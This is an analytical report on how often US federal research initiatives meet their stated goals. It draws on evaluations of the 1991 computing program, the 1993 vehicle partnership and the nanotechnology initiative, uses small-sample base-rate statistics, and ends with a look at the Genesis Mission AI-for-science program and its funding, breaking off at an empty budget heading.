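| Standing peer review (one committee that returns every year) | The agency running the program | Change from year to year | Whether to stop a program the members know well |

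Only GAO is clearly independent of the programs it examines. Academies committees are mostly unpaid scientists and engineers, many of whom work in the field whose funding they are assessing, and the agency under review often pays for the study. The president's science adviser usually co-chairs the main presidential council, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and also runs OSTP, which coordinates many of the programs PCAST reviews. Because of these ties, criticism from either body deserves more weight than praise, though the ties don't make the findings wrong.

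### The computing program of 1991

Congress passed the High Performance Computing Act in 1991, and nine agencies started the High Performance Computing and Communications program in fiscal 1992. The agencies' two technical goals for 1996 were to increase useful computing power a thousandfold, to a trillion operations per second, and the speed of computer networks a hundredfold, to a billion bits per second.

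In May 1993 GAO warned that the computing goal would probably not be met unless DARPA put more effort into system software, the programs that make a machine usable. The warning proved fairly accurate. A computer at Sandia passed a trillion operations per second on the standard speed test in December 1996, but the Energy Department had bought it to simulate nuclear weapons, and scientists did not run real research software at that speed until 1998. National research networks reached a billion bits per second in about 1999. Since the goal was "useful" power, the program counts as "met late", by two or three years.

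GAO's *High Performance Computing and Communications* (1994) covered the whole program, which the auditors described as a loosely coordinated group of research activities. They thought the program's two goals were so broad that people disagreed about what the "real" goals were. OSTP's guidelines from October 1992 required a plan for evaluating such programs, but two years later nobody had written one.

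The budget was also unreliable because each agency decided for itself what to count. The NSF included research on optical computing, while DARPA kept its optical research outside the program. The NSF also counted four of its supercomputer centers but left out a fifth, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. The auditors recommended common budget rules and a technical agenda with priorities, spending targets and expected results.

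Computer scientists Frederick Brooks and Ivan Sutherland led a second review, published as the National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995). The committee judged the program "generally successful so far" but described this as a qualitative judgment. It did not expect results measurable in dollars before the next decade, since major ideas in computing had taken 10 to 15 years to reach the market. It also found that much of the $1.1 billion requested for fiscal 1995 was not new money, but it could not determine how much was new because each agency treated the numbers differently.

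The two reviews agreed about the money but not about goals. GAO wanted specific targets. The committee argued that nobody is smart or lucky enough to plan the best research program, and it advised the government to treat the trillion-operation computer as "a research direction rather than a destination". The committee had a good case, because the target had already pushed the field toward machines with many processors, and buying a giant computer just to reach a number might have wasted money. But following the advice would have removed one of the program's two checkable goals. Scientists who review a research program often care more about the quality of the research than about whether the program's success can be measured.

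The program continued under other names, and by 2010 agencies were reporting more than $4 billion a year in spending on networking and computing research. For PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), an expert at a federally funded policy institute read the summaries of the 100 largest awards that NIH had counted toward this total in 2009:

| Was it computing research? | Awards | Value | Share of value |
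|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | $11 million | 2% |
| Borderline | 14 | $52 million | 9% |
| No | 77 | $497 million | 86% |
| No summary available | 5 | $15 million | 3% |

Most of the money paid for computers and software that biologists used in their own research. These purchases may have been worthwhile. One award of $250 million accounts for much of the result, but more than 75 percent of the remaining money also went to projects with no computing research. The largest awards may be unusual because equipment is expensive. The council also could not repeat the exercise at other agencies because they published less detail. It still concluded that the country was investing far less in computing research than the budget showed.

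Evaluators found the same accounting problem in 1994, 1995 and 2010. Their finding was accurate and is useful to anyone estimating an initiative's dedicated funding, but agencies did not fix the problem.

### The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles

On September 29, 1993, Clinton and the heads of Ford, General Motors and Chrysler announced a research partnership. Its best-known goal was to develop, by 2004, a family sedan with up to three times the fuel efficiency of a comparable 1994 model, or about 80 miles per gallon. The car could not cost more to own or be smaller, less safe or less useful. The partners promised a production prototype, meaning a car that a company could manufacture economically within three to five years, but they did not promise to sell it.

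Few federal initiatives have had as much outside scrutiny as the partnership. The National Academies reviewed it seven times between 1993 and 2001. According to GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000), the RAND Corporation, the Congressional Research Service, the Energy Department's inspector general and Congress's former technology office had also examined it.

The partnership met its early milestones. In 1997 it picked its most promising technologies, chiefly lightweight bodies and hybrid drivetrains that combined an electric motor with a small diesel engine. The Academies committee agreed with these choices. By March 2000 all three companies had shown concept cars, which demonstrate a technology but may be too expensive to make. DaimlerChrysler's car got 72 miles per gallon. General Motors expected its own to reach 80, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the Research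 Program of the Partnership for a New Generation* (2000), the sixth of the Academies reviews.

The remaining problems were cost and pollution. Batteries in the hybrids Japanese companies were already selling cost at least five times the partnership's target, and fuel cells cost about six times their target. The Environmental Protection Agency, a member of the partnership, had also issued strict new limits on soot and nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines struggle to meet. Without diesel, fuel economy could fall by as much as 25 percent. The committee pointed out this conflict in 2000 and wrote a year later that it knew of no substantive discussion of it since.

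In its seventh review, in 2001, the National Research Council committee concluded that combining 80 miles per gallon with an affordable price "appears out of reach" for 2004. It believed that no reasonable amount of money would ensure success, because good ideas and talented people were scarcer than funds, and said this had been clear for some time.

Readers of the earlier reviews could easily have missed it. In 1999 the committee reported good progress but also listed serious obstacles. Both statements were true. Engineers were improving nearly every part of the car, but a program can make good progress and still have no chance of meeting its deadline. A forecaster should look for the evaluators' opinion on whether the program will reach its stated goal by the stated date, and treat general praise for progress as weak evidence.

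The committee also noted that the goals allowed at least three definitions of success, only one of which required 80 miles per gallon. The partners seemed to be working toward the other two, though they had not said so openly.

GAO found the same kind of budget problem as in the computing program. The partnership had no appropriation of its own, and its $1.25 billion for fiscal 1995 through 1999 was the sum of existing programs at five agencies. Of that, 45 percent was either not coordinated with the partnership or only indirectly relevant to its goals, leaving about $690 million. The Commerce Department replied that the broader research also supported the goals, but the carmakers told GAO they could not get enough information about some of it to judge its relevance.

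In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced the partnership with FreedomCAR, which concentrated on hydrogen fuel cells and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), had a longer time frame. No production prototype meeting all the conditions appeared by 2004, so the goal is rated "not met". Several electric sedans sold today exceed 80 miles per gallon on the government's "equivalent" rating, but that rating ignores energy lost at power stations. Counting those losses would put most of these cars below 80.

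Honda and Toyota, which were not in the partnership, began selling hybrids in the United States in 1999 and 2000. These cars were smaller and less efficient than the American concept cars, but customers could buy them. Ford sold the first American hybrid, a sport utility vehicle, in 2004. Some analysts think the partnership spurred the Japanese companies to move faster. That would be a benefit, but the program was meant to make American carmakers more competitive.

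Meanwhile, American buyers had moved to larger vehicles. By 2001, sport utility vehicles, vans and pickup trucks made up 46 percent of new sales in this market, and the committee pointed out that improving them would save more fuel than improving sedans. Over 15,000 miles, a truck that gets 15 miles per gallon burns 1,000 gallons, and a sedan that gets 30 burns 500. A hybrid system that cuts fuel use by 20 percent therefore saves 200 gallons in the truck and 100 in the sedan.

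In *Research and Development*, Wells (2002) testified to Congress for GAO that the partnership had not reassessed its goal as buyers' tastes changed. He also credited it with interim milestones that let managers move money to the most promising technologies. The Academies committee had urged the partners to reconsider the goal in 2001, but the administration had already proposed cutting the program's budget, so it's unclear how much influence the review had. The technical results were limited, but Trinkle (2009), in *A Vehicle for Change*, found that relations between the government and the carmakers improved.

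This case shows that close evaluation isn't enough to secure delivery. Reviewers found the main obstacles years before the deadline but couldn't make batteries cheaper, change the emission limits or persuade Americans to buy sedans. The exascale project also had yearly outside reviews, and it succeeded, though it had other advantages. The Energy Department's rules required a large project to pass reviews before moving to its next stage, whereas the vehicle committee could only give advice. Reviews probably help more when someone has to act on them, though two programs are too few to prove it.

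### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Clinton proposed a national nanotechnology initiative in a January 2000 speech at the California Institute of Technology. He described materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold everything in the Library of Congress, and tests that could detect tumors only a few cells across. He said some of these goals might take 20 years or more.

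He offered them as possibilities and gave no dates. The agencies later adopted broader aims, such as leading the world in research, turning discoveries into products, training workers and developing the technology responsibly. None of these aims has a threshold, so the initiative scores "not checkable". Agencies have reported spending more than $40 billion on it since 2001.

Congress did more than usual to ensure outside evaluation. A law that George W. Bush signed in December 2003 required the National Academies to review the initiative every three years and a separate advisory panel to assess it every two years. Congress later changed the Academies' interval to four years.

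Evaluators repeatedly asked for better ways to measure the initiative's results. In 2002, before the law existed, an Academies committee recommended measures of whether the initiative was meeting its goals. In 2006, another committee decided it was too early to judge the economic effect and recommended a study of how to measure it. Presidential advisers and a further Academies committee asked for better measures in 2010 and 2013. GAO made a similar request in 2012 about research on the safety of nanomaterials.

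The agencies had a reasonable excuse. Nanotechnology is part of many products rather than a separate industry, so estimates of its sales depend on what one counts. If an $800 phone contains $100 worth of chips with nanoscale parts, counting the whole phone gives a figure eight times as large as counting only the chips. Even a correct total wouldn't show how much of those sales federal research had caused.

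But that excuse applies only to economic results. Officials could have recorded in 2000 how small a tumor doctors could detect, for example, and set a date to check again. Evaluators repeatedly judged the quality of the research without such figures, but they could not determine whether the initiative had delivered, because its founders had never defined what would count as delivering. Congress would have learned more by requiring a baseline at the start than a review every three years.

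### Do GAO's six characteristics predict delivery?

GAO drew up its list of six characteristics without testing whether strategies that score well on them deliver more often. If they do, forecasters could use the score as a predictor from the day a strategy is published. A test would need strategies with checkable goals, which the computing and quantum strategies that GAO has scored don't have.

The closest evidence comes from research on planning in general. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 31 studies of companies and public bodies and found that organizations with more strategic planning tended to perform moderately better. That is some reason to think planning helps, but well-run organizations may simply plan more. The studies also compare organizations rather than individual strategies, and they do not test GAO's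 particular list.

Two of the cases described so far don't fit this tendency. The vehicle partnership had a clear purpose, a numerical goal, dated milestones and a chart of who was responsible for what. It would probably have scored well on everything except resources, but it failed. The weapons laboratories of the 1990s planned badly but got their computers only a few months late. Two counterexamples don't disprove a tendency, but they show that a good planning document is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

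The most useful items on the list are probably measurable goals and a realistic source of funding, but a forecaster will already have considered both. The list is still a good guide to what outsiders will be able to check later.

### How often agencies follow recommendations

GAO reports the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented after four years. In recent years this has usually been about three-quarters, against a target of 80 percent. The rate shows that agencies take GAO seriously, and officials and reporters sometimes cite it as a sign that oversight works, but it doesn't measure whether programs succeed.

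Agencies and auditors can count a recommendation as done when the problem remains. On its page for the 1994 computing audit, GAO lists all five recommendations as "Closed – Implemented". For the one on budget rules, GAO notes that the White House guidance does not describe which activities belong in the program, and that this seems unlikely to change without action by Congress. PCAST found the same problem 15 years after that guidance. GAO also counts the technical agenda as implemented, although the program's documents lacked the spending targets GAO had asked for. Under a stricter standard that excludes these two, agencies implemented three of the five.

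The share of recommendations counted as implemented also depends on who counts them and when. For its 2010 report, PCAST asked the officials coordinating federal computing research about 17 recommendations it had made in 2007. They replied that they had worked on all of them and achieved five, or 29 percent. GAO waits four years before counting how many of its recommendations were implemented, partly because many changes take that long.

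The more basic reason is that most recommendations concern management, such as writing a plan, appointing a committee or publishing figures. An agency can do all of these and still lack a working technology, or ignore most of them and succeed if the technology is improving quickly and Congress keeps funding it. Auditors also have an incentive to recommend things agencies can do, which raises the implementation rate without necessarily improving results.

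To use follow-up as a predictor, a researcher would have to compare how well programs met their goals when they adopted their recommendations and when they did not. Even then, a difference might only show that healthy programs find it easier to do what auditors ask. For a single initiative, reading the recommendations themselves is more informative. If evaluators have asked for a measurable goal several times and the agency still hasn't set one, the program will probably end up as "not checkable".

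## Base rates from seventeen initiatives

Any initiative looks unique to the people running it, so a forecaster needs to know how often similar ones have met their goals. The table below covers seventeen well-known initiatives that presidents and Congress launched between 1961 and 2020. The scores measure each initiative's results as of December 2026 against the goal its founders first announced.

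The goals are of the four kinds described earlier: thresholds, products, outcomes and inputs. In the funding column, "yes" means Congress gave the initiative substantial dedicated funding in its early years, even if Congress later gave less than planned. "Partly" means the money came mostly from existing programs or was a fraction of the promised increase.

| Initiative | Goal as first stated | Kind of goal | Dedicated funding | Who led | Outcome |
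|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1961 | Land a man on the Moon and bring him home by the end of the decade | Threshold | Yes | NASA | Met on time |
| War on cancer, 1971 | Find a cure for cancer | Outcome | Yes | National Cancer Institute | Not checkable |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Develop machine intelligence and three military systems in ten years | Threshold | Yes | DARPA | Not met |
| Super Collider, 1987 | Build a 54-mile proton collider | Product | Yes, until 1993 | Energy Department | Not met |
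| Space Exploration Initiative, 1989 | Return to the Moon to stay, then go to Mars | Threshold | No | NASA | Not met |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 | Sequence all human DNA by 2005 | Product | Yes | NIH and Energy Department as equals | Met late |
| Computing program, 1991 | A trillion useful operations per second and billion-bit networks by 1996 | Threshold | Partly | Nine agencies | Met late |
| Vehicle partnership, 1993 | Prototype of an affordable 80-mile-per-gallon sedan by 2004 | Threshold | No | Several agencies and three carmakers | Not met |
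| Accelerated Strategic Computing, mid-1990s | 100 trillion operations per second by fiscal 2004 | Threshold | Yes | Energy Department | Met late |
| Nanotechnology, 2000 | Breakthroughs such as materials ten times as strong as steel | Threshold | Partly | Council | Not checkable |
| Constellation, 2004 | Return to the Moon by 2020 | Threshold | Yes, below plan | NASA | Not met |
| American Competitiveness Initiative, 2006 | Double three science budgets by 2016 | Input | Partly | No lead agency | Not met |
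| Materials Genome, 2011 | Bring new materials to market twice as fast | Outcome | Partly | Council | Not checkable |
| BRAIN, 2013 | Tools for a dynamic picture of the brain | Product | Yes, uneven | Several agencies, mainly NIH | Not checkable |
| National Strategic Computing, 2015 | An exascale computer by about 2025 | Threshold | Yes, for exascale | Council, with the Energy Department building the machine | Met on time |
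| National Quantum, 2018 | Keep American leadership in quantum science | Outcome | Partly | Council | Not checkable |
| Warp Speed, 2020 | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | Product | Yes | Joint command | Met late |

Two of the seventeen initiatives met their goals on time, four met them late, and six did not meet them. Nobody can check whether the other five met theirs. The delays ranged from about three months for the vaccines to about 18 years for the genome.

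The success rate depends on how a forecaster counts the five initiatives whose outcomes can't be checked. Leaving them out gives 6 successes in 12, or 50 percent. Counting them as failures gives 6 in 17, or 35 percent. Counting them as successes gives 11 in 17, or 65 percent.

The 12 checkable cases are the better comparison for a new initiative with a precise, dated goal. All 17 are better for estimating whether anyone will be able to confirm that a vaguely worded initiative succeeded, because a vague goal can itself prevent confirmation.

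Four of the eight initiatives launched since 2000 had uncheckable goals, compared with one of the nine before that. Presidents may have become vaguer about their goals. Vague programs from the 1970s and 1980s may also have been forgotten, while those from the 2010s still have websites and budget lines.

### The small-sample arithmetic

With so few cases, the plain percentage can mislead. One success in one attempt is a success rate of 100 percent, but nobody should conclude that failure is impossible. A standard remedy is to add half a success and half a failure before dividing. For k successes in n cases:

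estimate = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

With the correction, one success in one attempt gives 75 percent. The correction matters less as the sample grows, and 500 successes in 1,000 attempts still give 50 percent.

The 95 percent interval for this estimate comes from the beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over every possible success rate from 0 to 100 percent. For k successes in n cases, the curve's two parameters are k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5, and the interval runs from the curve's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* gives the formula under its usual name, the Jeffreys interval. For 2 successes in 12 cases, the parameters are 2.5 and 10.5. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 2.5, 10.5) gives the lower end, 4 percent, and BETA.INV(0.975, 2.5, 10.5) gives the upper end, 44 percent.

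| Question | Successes and cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met on time, checkable cases only | 2 of 12 | 19% | 4% to 44% |
| Met on time, all cases | 2 of 17 | 14% | 3% to 33% |
| Met on time or late, checkable cases only | 6 of 12 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| Met on time or late, all cases | 6 of 17 | 36% | 16% to 59% |

From these figures, a forecaster can say with some confidence that fewer than half of checkable initiatives meet their goals on time. The forecaster can't tell whether most eventually meet them, since 24 percent and 76 percent are both consistent with the record.

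Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the cases as independent random draws from one stable population, which they are not. Two of the successes, for example, involve the same computer. The Energy Department bought it under Accelerated Strategic Computing, and it met the 1991 program's speed target.

### Splitting the cases

Splitting the 12 checkable cases makes the groups very small:

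| Group | Met on time or late | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 4 of 8 | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| Products | 2 of 3 | 63% | 18% to 96% |
| Inputs | 0 of 1 | 25% | 0% to 85% |
| Outcomes | no checkable cases | | |
| Dedicated funding | 5 of 8 | 61% | 29% to 88% |
| Partial or no dedicated funding | 1 of 4 | 30% | 3% to 72% |

The kind of goal an initiative sets is a better guide to whether anyone can score it than to whether it succeeds. All three outcome goals were uncheckable, compared with two of the 13 thresholds and products. Among the 11 checkable goals, thresholds and products seem to have done about equally well, though 11 cases are too few to be sure.

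It looks more useful to separate goals for computer speed from the rest. Agencies met all three speed goals, two of them late. They met three of the other nine checkable goals, which gives an estimated success rate of 35 percent with an interval of 10 to 65 percent. Computers were getting faster every year regardless of federal programs, which helped agencies meet the speed goals. But it is easy to find a grouping like this after seeing the results, and even with three successes in three cases, the interval for speed goals starts at 46 percent.

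Initiatives with dedicated funding succeeded more often (5 of 8) than those without it (1 of 4). If funding made no difference and the six successes fell at random among the 12 cases, a gap at least this large would appear about 27 percent of the time, because 252 of the 924 possible arrangements put five or more successes in the funded group.

The funding split also depends on a single judgment. Evaluators could not work out how much of the 1991 computing program's budget was new money. Counting the program as funded changes the comparison to 6 of 9 against 0 of 3, which makes the split look much stronger. The competitiveness initiative poses a different problem because its goal was a budget, so the comparison counts the same fact as both funding and outcome.

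Success was even more strongly associated with whether Congress kept funding an initiative until the end. Of the six initiatives that received close to their planned funding throughout, five succeeded (Apollo, the genome project, the weapons computers, the exascale machine and the vaccines) and one, Strategic Computing, did not. Only one of the other six succeeded. This comparison is unfair, however, because a cancelled program loses its funding by definition. Forecasters also can't know at launch whether funding will last.

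### Two disputed scores

The Human Genome Project and the National Strategic Computing Initiative have the most debatable successes. Reasonable scorers could mark the genome project "met on time" because only about 8 percent of the genome was missing at its deadline. They could also mark the computing initiative "not checkable" because four of its five objectives had no test for success.

| Scoring | Met on time | Met on time or late |
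|---|---|---|
| As in the case table | 2 of 12 (17%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Genome project on time | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Computing initiative not checkable | 1 of 11 (9%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Both changes | 2 of 11 (18%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The on-time rate ranges from 9 to 25 percent depending on how these two cases are treated. That range falls within the original figure's interval of 4 to 44 percent, so the small number of cases matters more than the dispute over these two. The rate for eventual success hardly changes. It would also stay close to half, at 6 of 13 (46 percent), if a scorer read the war on cancer strictly, as a promise to find a cure, and marked it "not met".

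### Large projects around the world

Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning scholar who promoted reference class forecasting, has assembled a far larger sample of more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, going back to 1910 and covering more than 20 fields, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants (strategy+business, *Why do large projects go over budget?*). *How Big Things Get Done*, by Flyvbjerg and Gardner, reports that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent do both and also deliver the expected benefits.

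The last figure replaced a rougher one. Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) estimated that about one very large project in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers its benefits, and multiplied these rates to get about one in a thousand that manages all three. That calculation is correct only if the three rates are independent. If well-run projects tend to do well on everything, the true share could be as high as one in ten. The newer figure comes directly from projects in the database and is five times higher, but still very small.

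These numbers measure something different from delivery on a stated goal. Apollo landed on schedule but cost more than its early estimate, so it would fail Flyvbjerg and Gardner's test. Their 0.5 percent therefore should not be used as the base rate for reaching a stated goal. The 8.5 percent is closer, though it still excludes projects that reach their goals over budget.

Critics also doubt the database. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, repeats another researcher's complaint that the underlying data do not appear to be openly available, so outsiders cannot replicate the results. Chapman used public records for all 138 major English road schemes completed from 2001 through 2016. The typical scheme ran 2.4 percent over budget, and 42 percent came in on or under budget. Of the schemes with data, 93 percent had benefits worth at least as much as their cost.

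The results from Sweden are even better. Chapman's *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance* examines 228 road projects and 96 rail projects there. According to the Swedish transport agency, 93 percent of the road projects and 70 percent of the rail projects had achieved their intended benefits five years after opening. Both figures are far higher than Flyvbjerg and Gardner's 0.5 percent.

Part of the explanation is that English and Swedish roads are among the more routine things a government builds. Engineers have built thousands of them, and drivers will use them. Chapman also reports the median, or middle project, which the few disasters barely affect. In a Norwegian study of 620 road projects that Chapman cites, the median overrun was about 2 percent and the mean about 8 percent. The Swedish agency judges the benefits of its own projects with a yes or no, although the national audit office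 reviews its work.

The English figure for budgets, 42 percent, is close to Flyvbjerg and Gardner's 48 percent. The two sides disagree more about the size of overruns and whether the benefits arrive than about how often projects overrun. Both have a professional interest in the question. Flyvbjerg owns a consulting company in the field, and Chapman is a vice president of the Association for Project Management.

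For federal initiatives, the choice of baseline matters more than this dispute. Both researchers compare results with the estimate at the final decision to build. By then planners have finished most of the design, and in Sweden cost estimates tend to rise considerably before that stage. A president announces a goal much earlier, often before anyone has designed anything. Even Flyvbjerg's pessimistic figures may therefore understate how far initiatives fall short of what was promised at launch.

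Optimistic estimates can also arise without dishonesty. Suppose ten proposals would each cost $100 million, and honest estimates range from $80 million to $120 million. If officials fund the three with the lowest estimates, all three will probably run over budget, even though the ten estimates were right on average. Presidents choose among proposals in much the same way, so the most attractive promise is more likely than the others to be overstated.

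A project's field also affects its risk. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared information technology projects with 22 other types and found their costs uniquely risky, mostly because of extreme overruns. The record of the federal speed goals suggests that this warning applies more to initiatives built around new software than to those that buy a faster computer.

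### NASA's major projects

GAO's yearly review of NASA covers all of the agency's major projects, which are those with an estimated cost above $250 million. This makes it a useful reference class because it isn't limited to famous projects. GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, lists 52 projects whose development ended between 2007 and 2026. NASA cancelled three of them, and two satellites, Glory and the first Orbiting Carbon Observatory, never reached orbit. The other 47 launched or met an equivalent milestone. The formula gives an estimate of 90 percent, with an interval of 80 to 96 percent.

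NASA usually finishes the projects it starts building, but often late or over budget. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 projects that had completed development or were in the last phase of it, and found that 30, or 57 percent, had kept cost growth below 15 percent of the original estimate. Three projects for the Artemis Moon program accounted for nearly $7 billion of the overruns, almost half the total. Among the projects GAO reviewed in 2026, an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft first flew more than three and a half years late, while a probe to study the edge of the solar system launched three months early.

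The 90 percent figure is much higher than the 50 percent for the checkable initiatives because GAO starts counting later. NASA sets a project's baseline only after a preliminary design, when engineers should have finished developing the technology. Projects stopped before then never join the list of 52. NASA has recently stopped or paused work on several early-stage projects, including one to bring rock samples back from Mars. None of the three presidential plans to return to the Moon would have qualified for the list when announced, although some of the hardware that came out of them later did.

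NASA's finished projects make a better reference class than its current ones. In 2026, GAO's figures showed five of the 18 projects in development behind their original schedules. The 13 that were not behind included an electric aircraft project that NASA had cancelled and three projects on which it had stopped or paused work. A project can also appear on schedule because it is too new to have fallen behind.

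### Paul Light's studies of government

In *Government's Greatest Achievements of the Past Half Century* (2000), the political scientist Paul Light tried to judge the whole federal record. He started with 538 major laws, grouped them by the problem they addressed and kept the 50 problems that had received the most effort. He then sent a questionnaire to 1,039 professors of history and political science. The 450 who replied rated each effort's importance, difficulty and success on a four-point scale.

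Professors gave the 50 government efforts an average success rating of 2.5. Promoting scientific and technological research scored 2.88 and space exploration 2.84, the tenth and eleventh highest. Ensuring an adequate energy supply scored 2.20.

These ratings measure reputation, not whether the government met a stated goal. Light grouped the National Cancer Act with polio vaccination and medical research under one effort, "reduce disease", which scored 2.91. The vaccine's success may well have raised the group's score. Of the professors surveyed, 82 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and they may have rated government more generously than other people would.

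Light's later work gives almost the opposite impression. *Endeavors, Achievements, and Breakdowns* (Light 2013) used Pew Research Center polls to identify 34 government stories that the public had followed closely between 2000 and 2012. Of these, 32 were about failures, and the two successes were a tire recall and a Mars rover landing. The 94 percent figure reflects which stories people notice, not how often government programs fail.

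Light also found, for example, that weak performance measurement contributed to 18 of the 32 failures. Light did not study a matching group of successes, so the figure doesn't show how common this weakness was among successful programs or how much it raises the chance of failure.

### Which initiatives people remember

Like Light's news stories, the seventeen initiatives are a skewed sample. They are well known, and an initiative usually becomes well known by succeeding, failing expensively or lasting a long time. An initiative that a president announced and Congress ignored within a year is likely to be missing. Nobody keeps a complete list of federal initiatives from which to draw a representative sample.

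Adding four plausible candidates lowers the rate from 6 of 12 to 7 of 16, or 44 percent. The supersonic airliner and the Clinch River breeder reactor failed, Artemis missed its 2024 landing date, and communications satellites succeeded. People tend to remember successes like the Moon landing, so forgotten initiatives probably did worse on average than remembered ones, and the true rate for checkable goals is more likely to be below 50 percent than above it.

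The choice of headline goal can also bias the rate upward. The exascale computer looks like the obvious goal of the 2015 computing order partly because it succeeded. If the chip research had succeeded and the computer had failed, later writers might have described the order as a program for new kinds of chips. Reporters did single out the exascale machine in 2015, which is some protection against this bias, but a scorer should always look for launch-day evidence of the headline goal.

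Scoring the computing order as five objectives instead of one initiative brings the total to 21 cases, of which nine are uncheckable. The rate among checkable cases stays at 6 of 12, but the rate among all cases falls from 35 to 29 percent. Either unit is acceptable if applied consistently, but a forecaster who splits only the initiatives with many successful parts will inflate the rate.

### Predictors that occur together

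The promising features tend to occur together. Eight of the ten initiatives with dedicated funding had checkable goals, compared with four of the seven others. The weapons laboratories' computers and the exascale machines each had a numerical target, steady funding, a single agency in charge and a technology that was already improving, so their successes count in favor of all four features.

Statisticians separate the effects of such features by comparing cases that differ in only one of them. Five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so with 12 checkable cases, most combinations have no cases. Even a large sample of this kind could not show how a vague goal affects delivery, because vague goals produce no outcomes to compare.

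It is sensible to make only one adjustment from the table, raising the starting estimate of about 50 percent to about 60 for strong dedicated funding or lowering it to about 30 without it, and even that adjustment is uncertain. Adding ten points each for a clear goal, dedicated funding, a lead agency and good reporting would give 90 percent, which nothing in the record supports. The eight funded, checkable initiatives already had most of those advantages, and five of them succeeded.

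## Forecasting the Genesis Mission and similar AI-for-science programs

In the seventeen past cases, agencies eventually met about half of the checkable goals, but nobody could check any of the three goals that promised a change in society or the economy. The Genesis Mission has both kinds of goals, so a single probability of "success" would not mean much. Separate forecasts on several narrower questions would be better, starting from what the mission has done in its first year.

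In an order of November 24, 2025, Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project and told the secretary of energy to build an American Science and Security Platform. The platform would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal research data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would use it to test hypotheses and run parts of experiments.

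Trump also listed broad aims, such as faster discovery, stronger national security and a higher return on research spending, without putting figures on them. The doubling goal, which has a deadline in late 2035, comes from the Energy Department. It counts as the headline goal because officials have made it the public reason for the program. The order contains no measure of research productivity and no 2025 baseline.

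### The first-year deadlines

| Task in the order | Due in 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| List at least 20 national challenges | January 23 | The department has a list of 26, but the date it sent the list to the science adviser is unconfirmed |
| Identify available computing resources | February 22 | Unconfirmed |
| Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | March 24 | Unconfirmed |
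| Review robotic laboratories | July 22 | Unconfirmed |
| Try to demonstrate the platform on one challenge | August 21 | Probably met |
| Send the president a progress report | November 24 | Unconfirmed |

The evidence for the August demonstration is good but indirect. Early in 2026 Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop that the department would unveil a "minimum viable product", a basic working version, later in the year. On July 22 the department selected 278 research projects and promised them access to the platform, according to The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). That promise does not prove that the platform had worked on a real challenge by August 21. The department was unlikely to miss this deadline, though, because Trump told the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform.

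The yearly report should cover the platform's status, the number of users, research results and partnerships with companies. Nobody has to publish it, and it is unclear whether the president has received the first one. The other unconfirmed tasks are also weak evidence of failure, since agencies can finish them without publishing proof.

### Where the money comes from

Officials and reporters cite several large sums for the mission, and they are not the same kind of money.

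| Kind of money | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| New appropriations | $265 million | Money for AI in the 2025 reconciliation law, passed before the mission existed |
| Energy Department awards | $320 million, then about $294 million | Mostly existing budgets |
| Commitments by about 15 agencies | More than $5 billion | Agencies' own budgets |
| Industry pledges | $2.5 billion | Computing time, access to AI models and other help in kind |
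| Senate proposal for fiscal 2027 | Up to about $468 million | A draft, not yet law |

The $265 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It combines $150 million for civilian AI research with $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The $150 million expired in September 2026, so it can't fund new awards in the mission's second year.

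The department announced the first $320 million in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), the money came from the reconciliation law and the department's other appropriations. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that most of it went to national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne. The department later invited teams to compete for about $294 million more. At least 57 percent of the funding for these two rounds must have come from sources other than the $265 million.

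In October 2026, the department announced further awards of $159 million for larger "Phase II" projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). These brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

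The $5 billion is the hardest figure to interpret. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies have committed it. Congress has not passed an appropriation for these commitments, so each agency has to find the money in its own budget, and some would have spent it on AI research anyway. Another reason for caution is that presidential advisers found in 2010 that agencies had counted ordinary equipment purchases as computing research. On the day the White House announced the $5 billion, the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

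Industry's $2.5 billion has a similar problem. A company that donates computing time can value it at the price customers pay, although spare capacity costs the company much less. Donors also benefit through the mission's consortium, whose members receive access to the department's data, expertise and facilities, according to IFP. The consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 in November.

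### The 2027 budget

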